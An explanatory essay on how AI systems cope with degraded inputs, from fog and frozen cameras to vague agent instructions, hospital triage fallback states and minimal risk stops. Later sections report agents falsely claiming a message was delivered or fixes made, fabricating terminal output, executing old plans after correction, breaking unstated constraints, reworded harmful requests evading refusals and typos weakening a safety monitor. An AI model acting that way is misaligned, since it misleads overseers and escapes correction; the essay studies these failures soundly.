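The effect of losing information depends on which information is lost. For example, a car might meet eight equally likely types of object. It must brake for a pedestrian, a cyclist, a dog and a fallen tree, but not for a plastic bag, dry leaves, steam or a shadow. Identifying the type takes three bits of information.

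Now suppose that fog leaves only one bit, which shows whether the object is one of the four types that require braking. Four types remain possible, so the best possible accuracy in identifying which of the eight types it is falls to 25%, but the braking decision can still always be correct. Suppose instead that the bit shows whether the object is light or dark, and that each shade includes two types that require braking and two that don't. The best identification accuracy is again 25%, but the braking decision is no better than chance.

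| What the input still shows | Best eight-way accuracy | Best braking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The exact type (3 bits) | 100% | 100% |
| Whether the type requires braking (1 bit) | 25% | 100% |
| Light or dark, unrelated to braking (1 bit) | 25% | 50% |

The two foggy inputs contain the same amount of information and give the same eight-way accuracy, so we can't tell from either figure whether the car is still safe. In the third case the car could brake for everything and hit nothing, but half its stops would be unnecessary.

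Prior knowledge can help a system guess what a degraded input leaves out. If 90% of the objects that require braking on a certain road are pedestrians, a system that can tell only that an object requires braking can guess "pedestrian" and be right 90% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from what the system learned earlier, and it disappears on a road with a different mix of objects. Similarly, software that sharpens a blurred face adds detail typical of faces, which may not match the person's actual face.

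A new observation can help more, because it adds information that *Y* never contained. The car might use a second sensor or take another picture from closer. A language model can ask the user what the instruction meant.

The inequality seems to conflict with the common practice of removing noise from a picture before classifying it. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) proves that, for two classes, no such processing can improve an optimal classifier, but it also studies when processing helps practical ones. A practical classifier may fail to use information that is present in the noisy picture, and removing the noise can make that information easier to use. A model can therefore perform poorly on a degraded input either because the information is gone or because the model cannot use information that is still there, and its designer can fix only the second problem.

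### Corrupted pictures

Later tests on corrupted images followed the approach of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults to photographs at increasing levels of severity and compares a classifier's errors with those of a reference model. Later benchmarks added artistic renderings and unusual viewpoints. Recent ones test *vision-language models*, which answer questions about pictures.

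Saxena and colleagues tested 11 such models with 49 types of corruption, most at three severities, for a total of 133 settings. Their main comparison covers nine models on multiple-choice questions, with 869 sampled from MMBench, where most answers depend on the picture, and 532 sampled from MMMU-Pro, which relies more on expert knowledge and reasoning.

How bad a picture looked was a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while a mild "glass blur", like the view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling (resizing the picture and interpolating new pixels) and elastic distortion. A tester who started with mild corruptions and stopped at the first harmless one would miss some of the most damaging ones.

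Flipping a picture top to bottom lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. Neither change destroys information, since anyone who knows about it can undo it exactly. The models were not told about the changes, and for some questions about colour or position they may have had no way to detect them. But much of the loss presumably came from weaknesses in the models, and training on flipped pictures might reduce it.

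Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures altogether to measure how much they helped. On MMBench, the pictures raised scores by 46.7 points on average, and the most severe resampling removed about two thirds of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, scored lower under two kinds of severe distortion than it did without any picture. A degraded input can evidently be worse than none, although undistorted pictures raised this model's score by only 7 points. All the models in the study have published weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the leading commercial systems.

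A model's accuracy can rise when a picture gets worse. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) applied 19 corruptions at five severities to questions they had chosen because the models' predictions responded to corruption. Across 13 models, mild corruption sometimes improved accuracy but made the probabilities behind the answers less reliable. Some wrong answers became right through unstable changes, while some right answers stayed the same but lost support. A tester who looked only at accuracy would miss this loss of reliability.

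The leading models also make visual mistakes on undegraded images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

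The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong. It still provides a baseline. If a model sometimes miscounts mugs in a clear photograph, the blur may not be the cause when it miscounts them in a blurred one, so testers need to run both the clean and degraded versions several times and compare the results.

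Extra reasoning helped far less on the visual questions than on text. The data processing inequality suggests one explanation, since it also applies to successive layers within a neural network. If the part of the model that encodes the picture drops a detail, later layers that work only from its output cannot recover that detail, however long the model reasons.

### Missing and frozen cameras

Losing a whole sensor differs from receiving a poor picture because the remaining information depends on what the other sensors can detect. Recent experiments test this on *vision-language-action models*, which control a robot from camera images and a written instruction.

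*Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 18 simulated kitchen tasks with 50 scenes each. With all cameras working, the model π0.5 completed 362 of the 900 scenes and GR00T N1.5 completed 405. The researchers then repeated only the successful scenes, permanently cutting off one group of cameras when the robot was 30%, 45% or 60% of the way through. This separates the effect of the missing cameras from the model's ordinary failures.

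When π0.5 lost the close-up camera on its wrist at the 30% mark, it completed only 5.9% of the pick-and-place scenes it had managed before. When it lost both wider views instead, it completed 23.9%. The wrist camera mattered more, probably because only it shows the object and the gripper in detail. For GR00T N1.5, the two losses were about equally harmful. It completed 16.3% without the wrist camera and 16.5% without the wider views. With no vision from that point, neither model completed any pick-and-place scenes.

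Later losses usually did less damage because less of the task remained. The damage also depended on the task. When GR00T N1.5 lost vision 30% of the way through, it still completed 11% of the small-appliance scenes it had completed before. Jiang and colleagues point out that training a model with some views missing can teach it to continue without them, but cannot recover what those views would have shown.

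A camera can also fail by repeating an old frame. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared this failure with a black picture. It tested versions of π0.5 and GR00T in simulated tasks with one scene camera and one wrist camera. Both models almost always succeeded with normal pictures. The table shows their success rates over 450 episodes per condition.

| Fault | π0.5 | GR00T |
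|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |
| Scene camera frozen | 5.8–9.3% across the two models | 5.8–9.3% across the two models |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0–3.6% across the two models | 0–3.6% across the two models |

A frozen picture did more harm than a black one, even though it contains more information about the scene. A frozen picture keeps showing a situation that no longer exists. With a frozen wrist camera, the robot's movements matched its normal ones almost perfectly for the first 20 steps, but by steps 50 to 79 their direction was practically unrelated to that of its normal movements.

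Two faults that both ruin a task can differ greatly in the damage they cause. When π0.5 controlled the robot with a wrist-camera fault from the start, the robot disturbed other objects in 5.3% of episodes if the picture was black and 42.7% if it was frozen. It pressed hard against something for several steps in 36% of the frozen-picture episodes and in none of the black-picture ones.

When the wrist fault began after the gripper had closed, though, both models dropped the object more often with a black picture than with a frozen one, perhaps because an old close-up of an object already in the gripper stays roughly correct. In a test where a real robot had to put a block in a bowl, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the scene camera's picture black and 5 of 10 with it frozen, but it failed every trial with the wrist camera's picture black or frozen. Ten trials per condition are few, but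 the wrist camera was also important in the simulations.

### Incomplete instructions

For a language model, the missing information is often something the user never wrote. This happens even in tests with supposedly clean inputs. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) reports that underspecified questions are widespread in four popular question-answering datasets, and that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash score significantly lower on these questions than on fully specified ones. Degraded inputs may therefore partly explain a low standard accuracy.

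In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared first questions with their final versions. In 176 pairs, the final question contained something new. Of these pairs, 45% had a first version that lacked a limit of scope, such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

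The team then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Without the scope or the technical terms, the reports covered significantly less of what the original question asked for in most tests. Removing preferences had less effect. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so a user could receive a well-sourced answer to a different question. The agents usually showed no sign that they had noticed the missing details. They also used more search terms that appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had retrieved, which suggests that they filled in the details from prior knowledge.

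Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers differ often fails to reveal that a request is ambiguous. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this method on underspecified programming tasks. The answers varied more than usual on average, but on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. On those tasks, the programs all followed the same reading of the request, whether or not it was the intended one.

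Shorter instructions are sometimes better. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) altered task descriptions for ten models and found that removing detail made their code worse in some cases and better in others, and that the two effects cancelled out when the description was rich. Specific words sometimes steered a model towards a wrong solution it had memorised. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits what a perfect reader could do with the text, because a real model may misuse a detail and do better without it.

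The consequences are more serious when an agent acts on the instruction. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on 69 task families in running computer systems and found that an unclear target was the main reason they changed the wrong thing. Cues about how much damage an action could do had only a weak effect.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the types of information that an instruction may lack. It uses 48 computer tasks, each written in seven versions: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The context includes details such as which file to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may access or change. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counted as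 a success if the agent finished the intended task and kept to its constraints.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
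| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents mostly failed to finish tasks that lacked a clear goal. When the constraints were missing, they finished as often as ever, but broke the unstated rules every time they finished. Counting only completed tasks would therefore show no degradation in the last row.

The zero is partly due to the test, which scores agents against rules they were never given and supplies tools that break those rules. No agent could have deduced all the rules from the instruction. But a careful employee might assume some of them without being told, such as a ban on opening stored credentials, so prior knowledge could have helped more than it did.

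The agents could also have asked for the missing information. Huang and colleagues did not answer questions during the runs, but they estimated the effect of answering by replacing the result of each run that contained a request with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. Success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, whereas one without constraints can finish the job without noticing that anything is missing.

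## Deciding which capabilities are essential

When the AM-Bench tests left out the constraints, agents finished as many tasks as usual but broke the unstated rules every time. They were resilient to the incomplete instructions if finishing the task was the only essential capability, but not if following the rules was essential too. Under NIST's definition, the system's owner decides which capabilities are essential.

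### From a list of functions to minimum levels

The example in this section is a triage assistant in a hospital's emergency department. It reads each new patient's vital signs, medical record and nurse's notes, and suggests who should see a doctor first. All the figures for it are invented.

The hospital starts by listing what the assistant does and estimating the harm of losing each function for an hour. A simple estimate is

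*H* = *n* × *q* × *s*

where *n* is the number of patients per hour who depend on the function, *q* is the chance that staff do not make up for its loss, and *s* is the severity of the resulting harm, from 0 to 100.

| Function | *n* | *q* | *s* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag patients in immediate danger | 2 | 20% | 100 | 40 |
| Warn when a rating rests on missing data | 4 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
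| Rank the other patients by urgency | 20 | 25% | 2 | 10 |
| Suggest tests | 15 | 10% | 2 | 3 |
| Forecast waiting times | 30 | 100% | 0.05 | 1.5 |

The waiting-time forecasts matter least, even though they reach the most patients. The figures also depend on staffing. If *q* for the first function doubles to 40% at night because the department has fewer nurses, the harm of losing that function also doubles.

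Multiplying and comparing totals can let many small harms outweigh a death. If 1,000 people an hour checked the forecasts on a website, losing the forecasts would score 50, more than losing the danger flags. The hospital can avoid this by ranking every function whose loss could kill someone above all the others. Brtis and colleagues mention more formal ways to set priorities, such as multi-attribute utility theory, which combines scores on several criteria into one. These can have the same problem if the owner lets any harm be traded for any other.

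Suppose the hospital decides that the danger flags and the missing-data warnings are essential. Each needs a minimum level. Overall accuracy would be a poor choice of measure, since the eight objects in fog showed that the same accuracy can go with perfect braking or with guesswork. The hospital instead requires the assistant to flag at least 95% of patients in immediate danger within two minutes. It also allows flags on no more than 30% of all patients, because an assistant that flagged everyone would never miss a case. Nurses working from a paper protocol catch 90%, so the hospital would gain nothing by accepting less than that from the assistant. (Financial regulators have a similar idea in impact tolerances, which limit how much disruption a bank's important services may suffer.)

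Brtis and colleagues offer a sentence template for such requirements, with slots for the system and its state, the adversity, the resulting stress, the capability affected, the time period, and a target with its metric. For the hospital, a requirement might be: "When the laboratory's computers fail for up to four hours and no blood results arrive, the triage assistant, in its reduced state, shall flag at least 95% of patients in immediate danger within two minutes of the nurse's first readings." A requirement such as "the system shall be resilient to missing data" would leave most of the slots empty.

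### Reduced states and the conditions for changing between them

The hospital can now define an ordered set of states, each of which gives up more than the one before.

| State | What the assistant still does | Enters when | Leaves when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything | – | – |
| Reduced | Danger flags, missing-data warnings, ranking | Blood results are an hour late, or records are down for 5 minutes | Both have been normal for 30 minutes |
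| Minimal | Danger flags, missing-data warnings | One of five vital signs is missing for over 10% of patients | All five have been arriving for 30 minutes |
| Handover | Nothing, and the screen directs nurses to the paper protocol | Two or more vital signs are missing for over 10% of patients, or a self-check fails | The self-check succeeds and a senior nurse confirms that the cause is gone |

The hospital has to test each state separately. If the flags catch only 92% of patients in danger when one vital sign is missing, the minimal state does not meet the requirement and the assistant should go straight to handover.

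Leaving a state takes longer than entering it, which stops the assistant from switching back and forth when a connection is unreliable. The entry conditions also ignore very short faults. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers cars that park themselves, makes a similar allowance. If a temporary positioning error makes a car appear to have left its permitted area, the car may carry on immediately, but if it detects misuse or damage to itself, it must go directly to a stop.

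A single ladder of states is a simplification. Five inputs that can each fail separately give 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 combinations, and busy staff could not remember a different mode for each. With a single ladder, though, the assistant sometimes gives up a function it could have kept.

Handover works only if the nurses can take over in time. Moskalenko and colleagues recommend that people replace automation in conditions it is not prepared for, but only where there is time to intervene. Brtis and colleagues describe a *neutral state*, in which operators can safely do nothing while they work out what to do. A car parked at the roadside comes much closer to this than an emergency department, which has no neutral state because its patients may get worse in the meantime.

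### The minimal risk condition

In automated driving, the ability to reach a safe stop should be the last one lost. SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, calls the result a *minimal risk condition*. At level 3, a human driver must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to this condition, while at levels 4 and 5 the driving system must do so itself.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. A driverless vehicle must bring itself to this state when it reaches the limits of its designed operating conditions, when a failure prevents it from driving, or when a passenger requests it. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² and stop "in the safest possible place". It may leave this state only when its own checks or an operator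 confirm that the cause is gone.

The safest place for a vehicle to stop depends on the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might pull over to the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) might have to stop immediately.

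This flexibility can make the requirement meaningless. As an article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out, if the minimal risk condition is whatever state a driving system can reach in the circumstances, the system always reaches it. Even a car that can only stop in its own lane would always meet the requirement.

The article distinguishes the *attainable* condition from the *expected* one, which depends on the road and the rest of the vehicle but not on the driving system. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be the best any driving system could do, so it is both attainable and expected. If a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors, the car may be unable to detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may then be the best it can do, but the expected condition is still a stop on the shoulder, so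 the driving system has failed. The distinction is sometimes unclear because a component such as a brake actuator could count as part of the driving system or of the rest of the vehicle.

The hospital has to base the minimum on what patients need. It faces the same temptation to set the minimum at whatever the assistant achieves without blood results, which would make it impossible for the assistant to fall short.

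A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, explains that the requirements set out when a vehicle must stop to reduce risk, but not how or where. It could stop in its lane, for example, or drive to the nearest parking spot. *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft regulations submitted in April by the engineering association SAE, pointed out that manufacturers would have to report a failure to make such a stop, but not a successful stop in an unsafe place. Statistics based on those reports would miss these unsafe stops.

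### When stopping is itself a failure

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2026 a driverless car reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach, a problem that recurred during the later San Francisco blackout. In 2024 several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic. Such reports cannot show how often stopping does harm or how many crashes it prevents, but they include people whom a measure of crash risk leaves out, such as a patient waiting for an ambulance.

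Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe the minimal risk condition as the least risky state available, which may still be unsafe. They list nearly 30 reasons for entering it, from flash ice to violent interference by passengers, and find large gaps in the rules for what happens next. The rules do not specify how to remove the car from the road if the cause persists, or what to do about a partial failure, such as the loss of backup power, when it may be safer to "limp" to a better position than to wait. The 2022 EU regulation does let an operator request a move to a nearby spot at up to 6 km/h, but the operator may have to judge from incomplete data whether the move is wise, while watching several other cars.

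Degraded inputs make it even harder to choose where to stop, because the fault that forces a car to stop may also prevent it from detecting what is around it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car which stops without analysing its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends in a minimal risk condition.

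Stopping is safe if nothing gets worse while the system is idle and the idle system is not in anyone's way. An inspection robot in an empty tunnel usually meets both conditions. A triage assistant that stops without alerting the nurses fails the first, because patients go unflagged, and a robotaxi stopped in front of an ambulance fails the second. In such cases the owner should count stopping as a loss of service and plan another fallback, such as a handover or a slow move out of the way.

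### Safety behaviour under degraded inputs

Apart from the missing-data warnings, everything on the hospital's list is an ordinary service. People who use an assistant built on a language model also depend on it to refuse harmful requests, report uncertainty, stay within its authorised tasks and remain open to human correction. If bad inputs disable these safety behaviours while the ordinary services continue, the assistant may be more dangerous than if it had stopped. That is a good reason to call the behaviours essential, set minimum levels for them and test them on degraded inputs.

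A minimum level for refusals should cover the worst case as well as the average. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, refused more than 94% of reworded harmful requests, but about a third of the original requests got past a model in at least one rewording. These figures are compatible because if each rewording had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven succeeded would be 1 − 0.94<sup>7</sup> ≈ 35%.

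Ordinary typing errors can affect the monitoring around a model more than the model itself. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that a few typos mostly left the responses of three small models unchanged, though heavy corruption sometimes weakened refusals. The paper also tested a monitor that looks for malicious requests in one model's internal activations. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, about three typing errors per message reduced the monitor's detection rate from 97.4% to 85.4%. Testing only the model's answers would not have revealed this drop. Reading the activations slightly later in the text recovered most of the loss.

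A model that still refuses when its inputs are degraded may stop refusing after an update. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests that formulaic refusals, such as a fixed apology, are easy to train into a model and easy for later training to overwrite. The hospital would need to repeat its tests after every update.

The evidence on reporting uncertainty is less encouraging. *AbstentionBench* (2025) measured how often language models declined to answer when they should have. The models did so almost every time on one dataset but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient information. Larger models were no better. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites findings that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, and that models filled in omitted facts without saying so 41.1% of the time. A hospital that replaced its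 assistant with a more accurate one could therefore end up with one that is worse at reporting uncertainty, which is an essential function.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions. Warning the models that details might be missing barely changed their accuracy, and several stayed overconfident. This is weak evidence about missing data, because nothing was removed from the questions and a model could reasonably have ignored the warnings. Another test replaced the correct answer with an option to declare the information insufficient, and some models still chose wrong answers with high confidence, but this test also left the patient's details intact. GPT-5, the strongest of the five, was slightly underconfident in the first test, so overconfidence is evidently not inevitable.

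A failed input can also lead an agent to go beyond what its user authorised. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test in simulated workplaces, GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 got an error because a message channel could not be found. They posted the message to Slackbot, an automated account, and reported that it had reached the intended recipient. The user would not have accepted this fallback, and the false report hid it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined real failures of coding agents and found that 40.4% involved broken constraints and 18.3% bypassed authorisation. These are shares of known failures, so they do not show how often agents fail or whether bad inputs caused the failures.

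There is less evidence on human correction. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates test scenarios for agents, describes cases where an agent acknowledged a correction but carried out its old plan under pressure. It proposes cancelling all pending actions until the agent passes a check on the correction, and adding a stop mechanism that the agent cannot bypass. Software outside the model can enforce both, so neither has to depend on how well the model understood the correction.

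Safety behaviours also need upper limits, like the one on danger flags. An assistant that refused to process any note mentioning an overdose would fail some of the patients who need it most. One that reported uncertainty about every patient would not help the nurses.

### The objection that resilience is neutral about ends

A system that keeps pursuing a bad goal through every disturbance is also resilient. For Brtis and colleagues, an adversity can come even from a friendly party, so read literally, their definition covers a shutdown command, which reduces capability to zero. Their techniques for dealing with adversity include evasion, deception and avoiding detection. These make sense for a stealth aircraft, but a fraud program that hides from investigators and restarts whenever they remove it uses them too, and nothing in the definition makes it less resilient.

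One option is to count authorised interruption as an essential capability. A stop command is then an input the system must handle correctly, and resisting it is a failure. Rules for driverless vehicles already include similar requirements. A 2022 EU regulation requires that passengers be able to request a stop, and the European Commission's 2026 parking rules include tests in which someone overrides the system from inside or outside the car.

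It matters how interruption enters the list. In the hospital's table, losing all five functions for an hour costs 84.5 points. If ignoring a stop command counted as a harm of 60, a system that minimised total harm would keep running. Interruption therefore has to be a condition on every choice, which no amount of useful service can outweigh:

*P*(stopped within *t*<sub>stop</sub> | authorised command) ≥ 1 − *ε*

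Here *t*<sub>stop</sub> is the time allowed for reaching a safe state and *ε* is a very small tolerated failure rate.

The system must also recognise an authorised command, even though commands may arrive late, garbled or from an impostor. An attacker can easily switch off a system that obeys anything resembling a command, but a system that requires proof may ignore a genuine command during a network fault. An inspection robot can usually obey doubtful commands, since a needless stop only wastes time. For the triage assistant, where a false stop could lead to deaths, the hospital might install a physical switch that only staff can reach. A vehicle can also treat the loss of contact as a reason to stop, and Kröger and Brettin include an interrupted radio connection in their list.

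A stop mechanism is useful only if supervisors can tell when to use it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* describes coding agents that claimed fixes they never made and fabricated terminal output as evidence. A supervisor who believes such a report has no reason to intervene, so honest reporting needs the same protection as the ability to interrupt the system.

The reply does not help when the person in authority shares the bad goal. The fraud program's owner can stop it at any time but does not want to. Protected interruption makes a system answerable to whoever controls it, which is valuable when that is a responsible hospital but not when it is a criminal. Whether a system's goal is acceptable is a separate question from whether the system is resilient.

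### Who sets the list

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement and notes that developers and deployers may see a system differently. Analysis can reveal a trade-off between two aims, but choosing between them depends on values.

Developers know best what a system can do, and may be tempted to set the minimum to match. The EU's 2026 parking rules leave some room for this, because the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect. As with the attainable stop, the limit depends partly on the system's ability. But the approval authority sets the pass criteria and can require additional tests.

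A regulator can also protect people who are not the developer's customers. Under the 2022 EU regulation, a driverless vehicle must not prioritize its occupants' lives over those of people outside it. A manufacturer competing for buyers might have favored the occupants. But a regulator may also overlook some of the people affected. Tandon and colleagues note that San Francisco's transport agency reported driverless cars blocking fire stations and intruding on emergency scenes. Firefighters could have raised these problems before the cars were on the road.

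Affected people may also notice poor performance for some patients that an overall average hides. Suppose 10% of the hospital's patients in immediate danger need an interpreter, and the nurses' notes about them are less complete. If the assistant flags 70% of these patients and 98% of the others, its overall rate is 95.2%, which meets the hospital's minimum. A patients' organization could reasonably demand that the minimum apply to each group separately.

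Suppose the developer's default setting flags half of all patients, but the nurses can respond to no more than 30%. If nobody resolves the disagreement, the default stays in place and the developer has in effect made the decision. NIST recommends resolving trade-offs openly, with reasons, and consulting a broad range of interested parties. The regulator could set minimum levels that the hospital may raise but not lower, and the hospital could publish its reasons for the remaining choices.

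Sometimes no setting meets everyone's minimum. If the assistant cannot flag 95% of the patients in danger in each group without flagging more than 30% of all patients, the hospital has to employ more nurses, find a better assistant or go back to the paper protocol.

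## Noticing that an input is degraded

The hospital's triage assistant moves to its reduced state when blood results are an hour late, a delay it can detect with only a clock. A result that arrives on time but belongs to another patient is much harder to detect, and the assistant stays in its full state until it or a nurse notices the error.

A detector gives each input a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score can come from the model's confidence, or from comparing the input with the training data, another source of information or known facts about the world.

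### Confidence and calibration

The detector that needs the least extra computation uses a classifier's *confidence*, the highest probability it gives to any answer, because the model already produces this number. If the assistant usually rates patients with at least 90% confidence, a series of ratings at 55% suggests that something is wrong with its inputs.

This works only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right:

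*P*(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c*

Developers check a model's calibration by grouping test answers by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If the model is right on 150 of 200 answers that it gave with 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A common correction, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. But developers usually choose the constant using clean data, so it may be wrong for the degraded inputs that the detector is meant to catch.

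Low confidence also has causes other than a degraded input, such as a patient who really is a borderline case. And a model can have good reason to be confident even when it has the wrong input. If the assistant receives another patient's blood results by mistake, those results may still point clearly to one rating.

### Distance from the training data

An *out-of-distribution score* measures how unlike the training data an input is. One widely used score, the Mahalanobis distance, takes into account which readings normally go together. For two readings it is

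*d*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are the readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between them.

Suppose upper and lower blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, *d*² is 2.5, which is unremarkable. If the upper reading is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the lower one is 1.5 below, *d*² is 22.5. With normally distributed readings, only about one patient in 77,000 would have a *d*² that high, although neither reading is unusual alone. For pictures, developers usually apply the same idea to the features that a neural network extracts, because distances between raw pixels mean little.

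An unusual input may still be correct. A leaking heart valve can cause this combination of high and low pressure, so the assistant should not dismiss the reading as a sensor fault.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the cuff fails and software replaces both missing readings with average values, *z*₁ and *z*₂ are zero and so is *d*², which is the most normal score possible. A frozen camera can escape detection in a similar way, because it repeats a frame that was ordinary when the camera took it.

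### Disagreement and constraints

A second source of information can reveal wrong readings that look normal. If the clip on a patient's finger reports a pulse of 60 and the electrodes on the chest report 110, one of them is probably wrong. Two sensors are not enough to identify which, but with three the system can take the middle value.

Comparing sensors to detect a fault relies on the sensors failing separately. If each of three sensors independently fails 1% of the time, at least two fail together only about 0.03% of the time. But fog dims three cameras at once, and their images may then match while all leaving out the car ahead. Radar usually sees through fog much better than cameras do, so a mixture of sensor types offers more protection than several copies of one type.

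Developers may also train several models on the same task and treat differing answers as a warning. But models trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and they may well agree if they all receive the wrong patient's record. Comparing repeated answers from one model has the same weakness, as the programming tests with underspecified requests showed.

A system can check an input against constraints, which are facts that hold for every patient or every scene. Oxygen saturation cannot exceed 100%, and diastolic blood pressure cannot be higher than systolic. If a robot's arm has moved but the picture from its wrist camera has not changed at all, the camera has probably frozen. The number of rows received from a database query should match the number of rows in the database that fit the query.

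Constraint checks raise few false alarms and indicate what has gone wrong, which helps in choosing a fallback. However, someone has to think of each constraint in advance, and a value that is wrong but possible passes them all.

### The price of a false alarm

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more degraded inputs but also raises more false alarms. If *π* is the share of inputs that are degraded, the average cost per input at threshold *τ* is

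*C*(*τ*) = *π* *m*(*τ*) *c*<sub>miss</sub> + (1 − *π*) *a*(*τ*) *c*<sub>alarm</sub>

where *m* is the share of degraded inputs that the detector misses, *a* is the share of normal inputs that set it off, and the two *c* terms are the costs of a miss and of a false alarm.

The table shows two possible thresholds for an invented detector that checks 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are degraded.

| Threshold | Degraded inputs caught | Degraded inputs missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
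|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 50 | 58% |

The low threshold avoids 20 misses but causes 445 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 22 times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely for the triage assistant, where a miss could lead to a death and a false alarm takes up a minute of a nurse's time.

But each false alarm does more harm when there are many of them. If only 10 of the 10,000 inputs were degraded, fewer than 2% of alarms at the low threshold would be real, and nurses would soon learn to ignore them. Combining detectors adds more false alarms, since four independent detectors that each raise one on 2% of normal inputs will together raise at least one on almost 8% of those inputs.

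Ignoring very short faults, as the hospital's entry conditions do, also removes false alarms, but it delays the detection of longer faults. A car at motorway speed travels about 30 metres during each second of delay.

### What agents notice when tools fail

An agent built on a language model has to judge every result its tools return, so it acts as a kind of detector. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how well agents do this. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. Most of the 1,920 trials included one deliberate fault.

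Three of the faults produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool, or a message rejecting a parameter as if its name had changed. In the fourth, the tool appeared to work but returned a wrong value in the right format. For instance, Kraishan's software might change a number by 20% to 60% or drop an item from a list. Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

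| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result, no fault | 26.8% |

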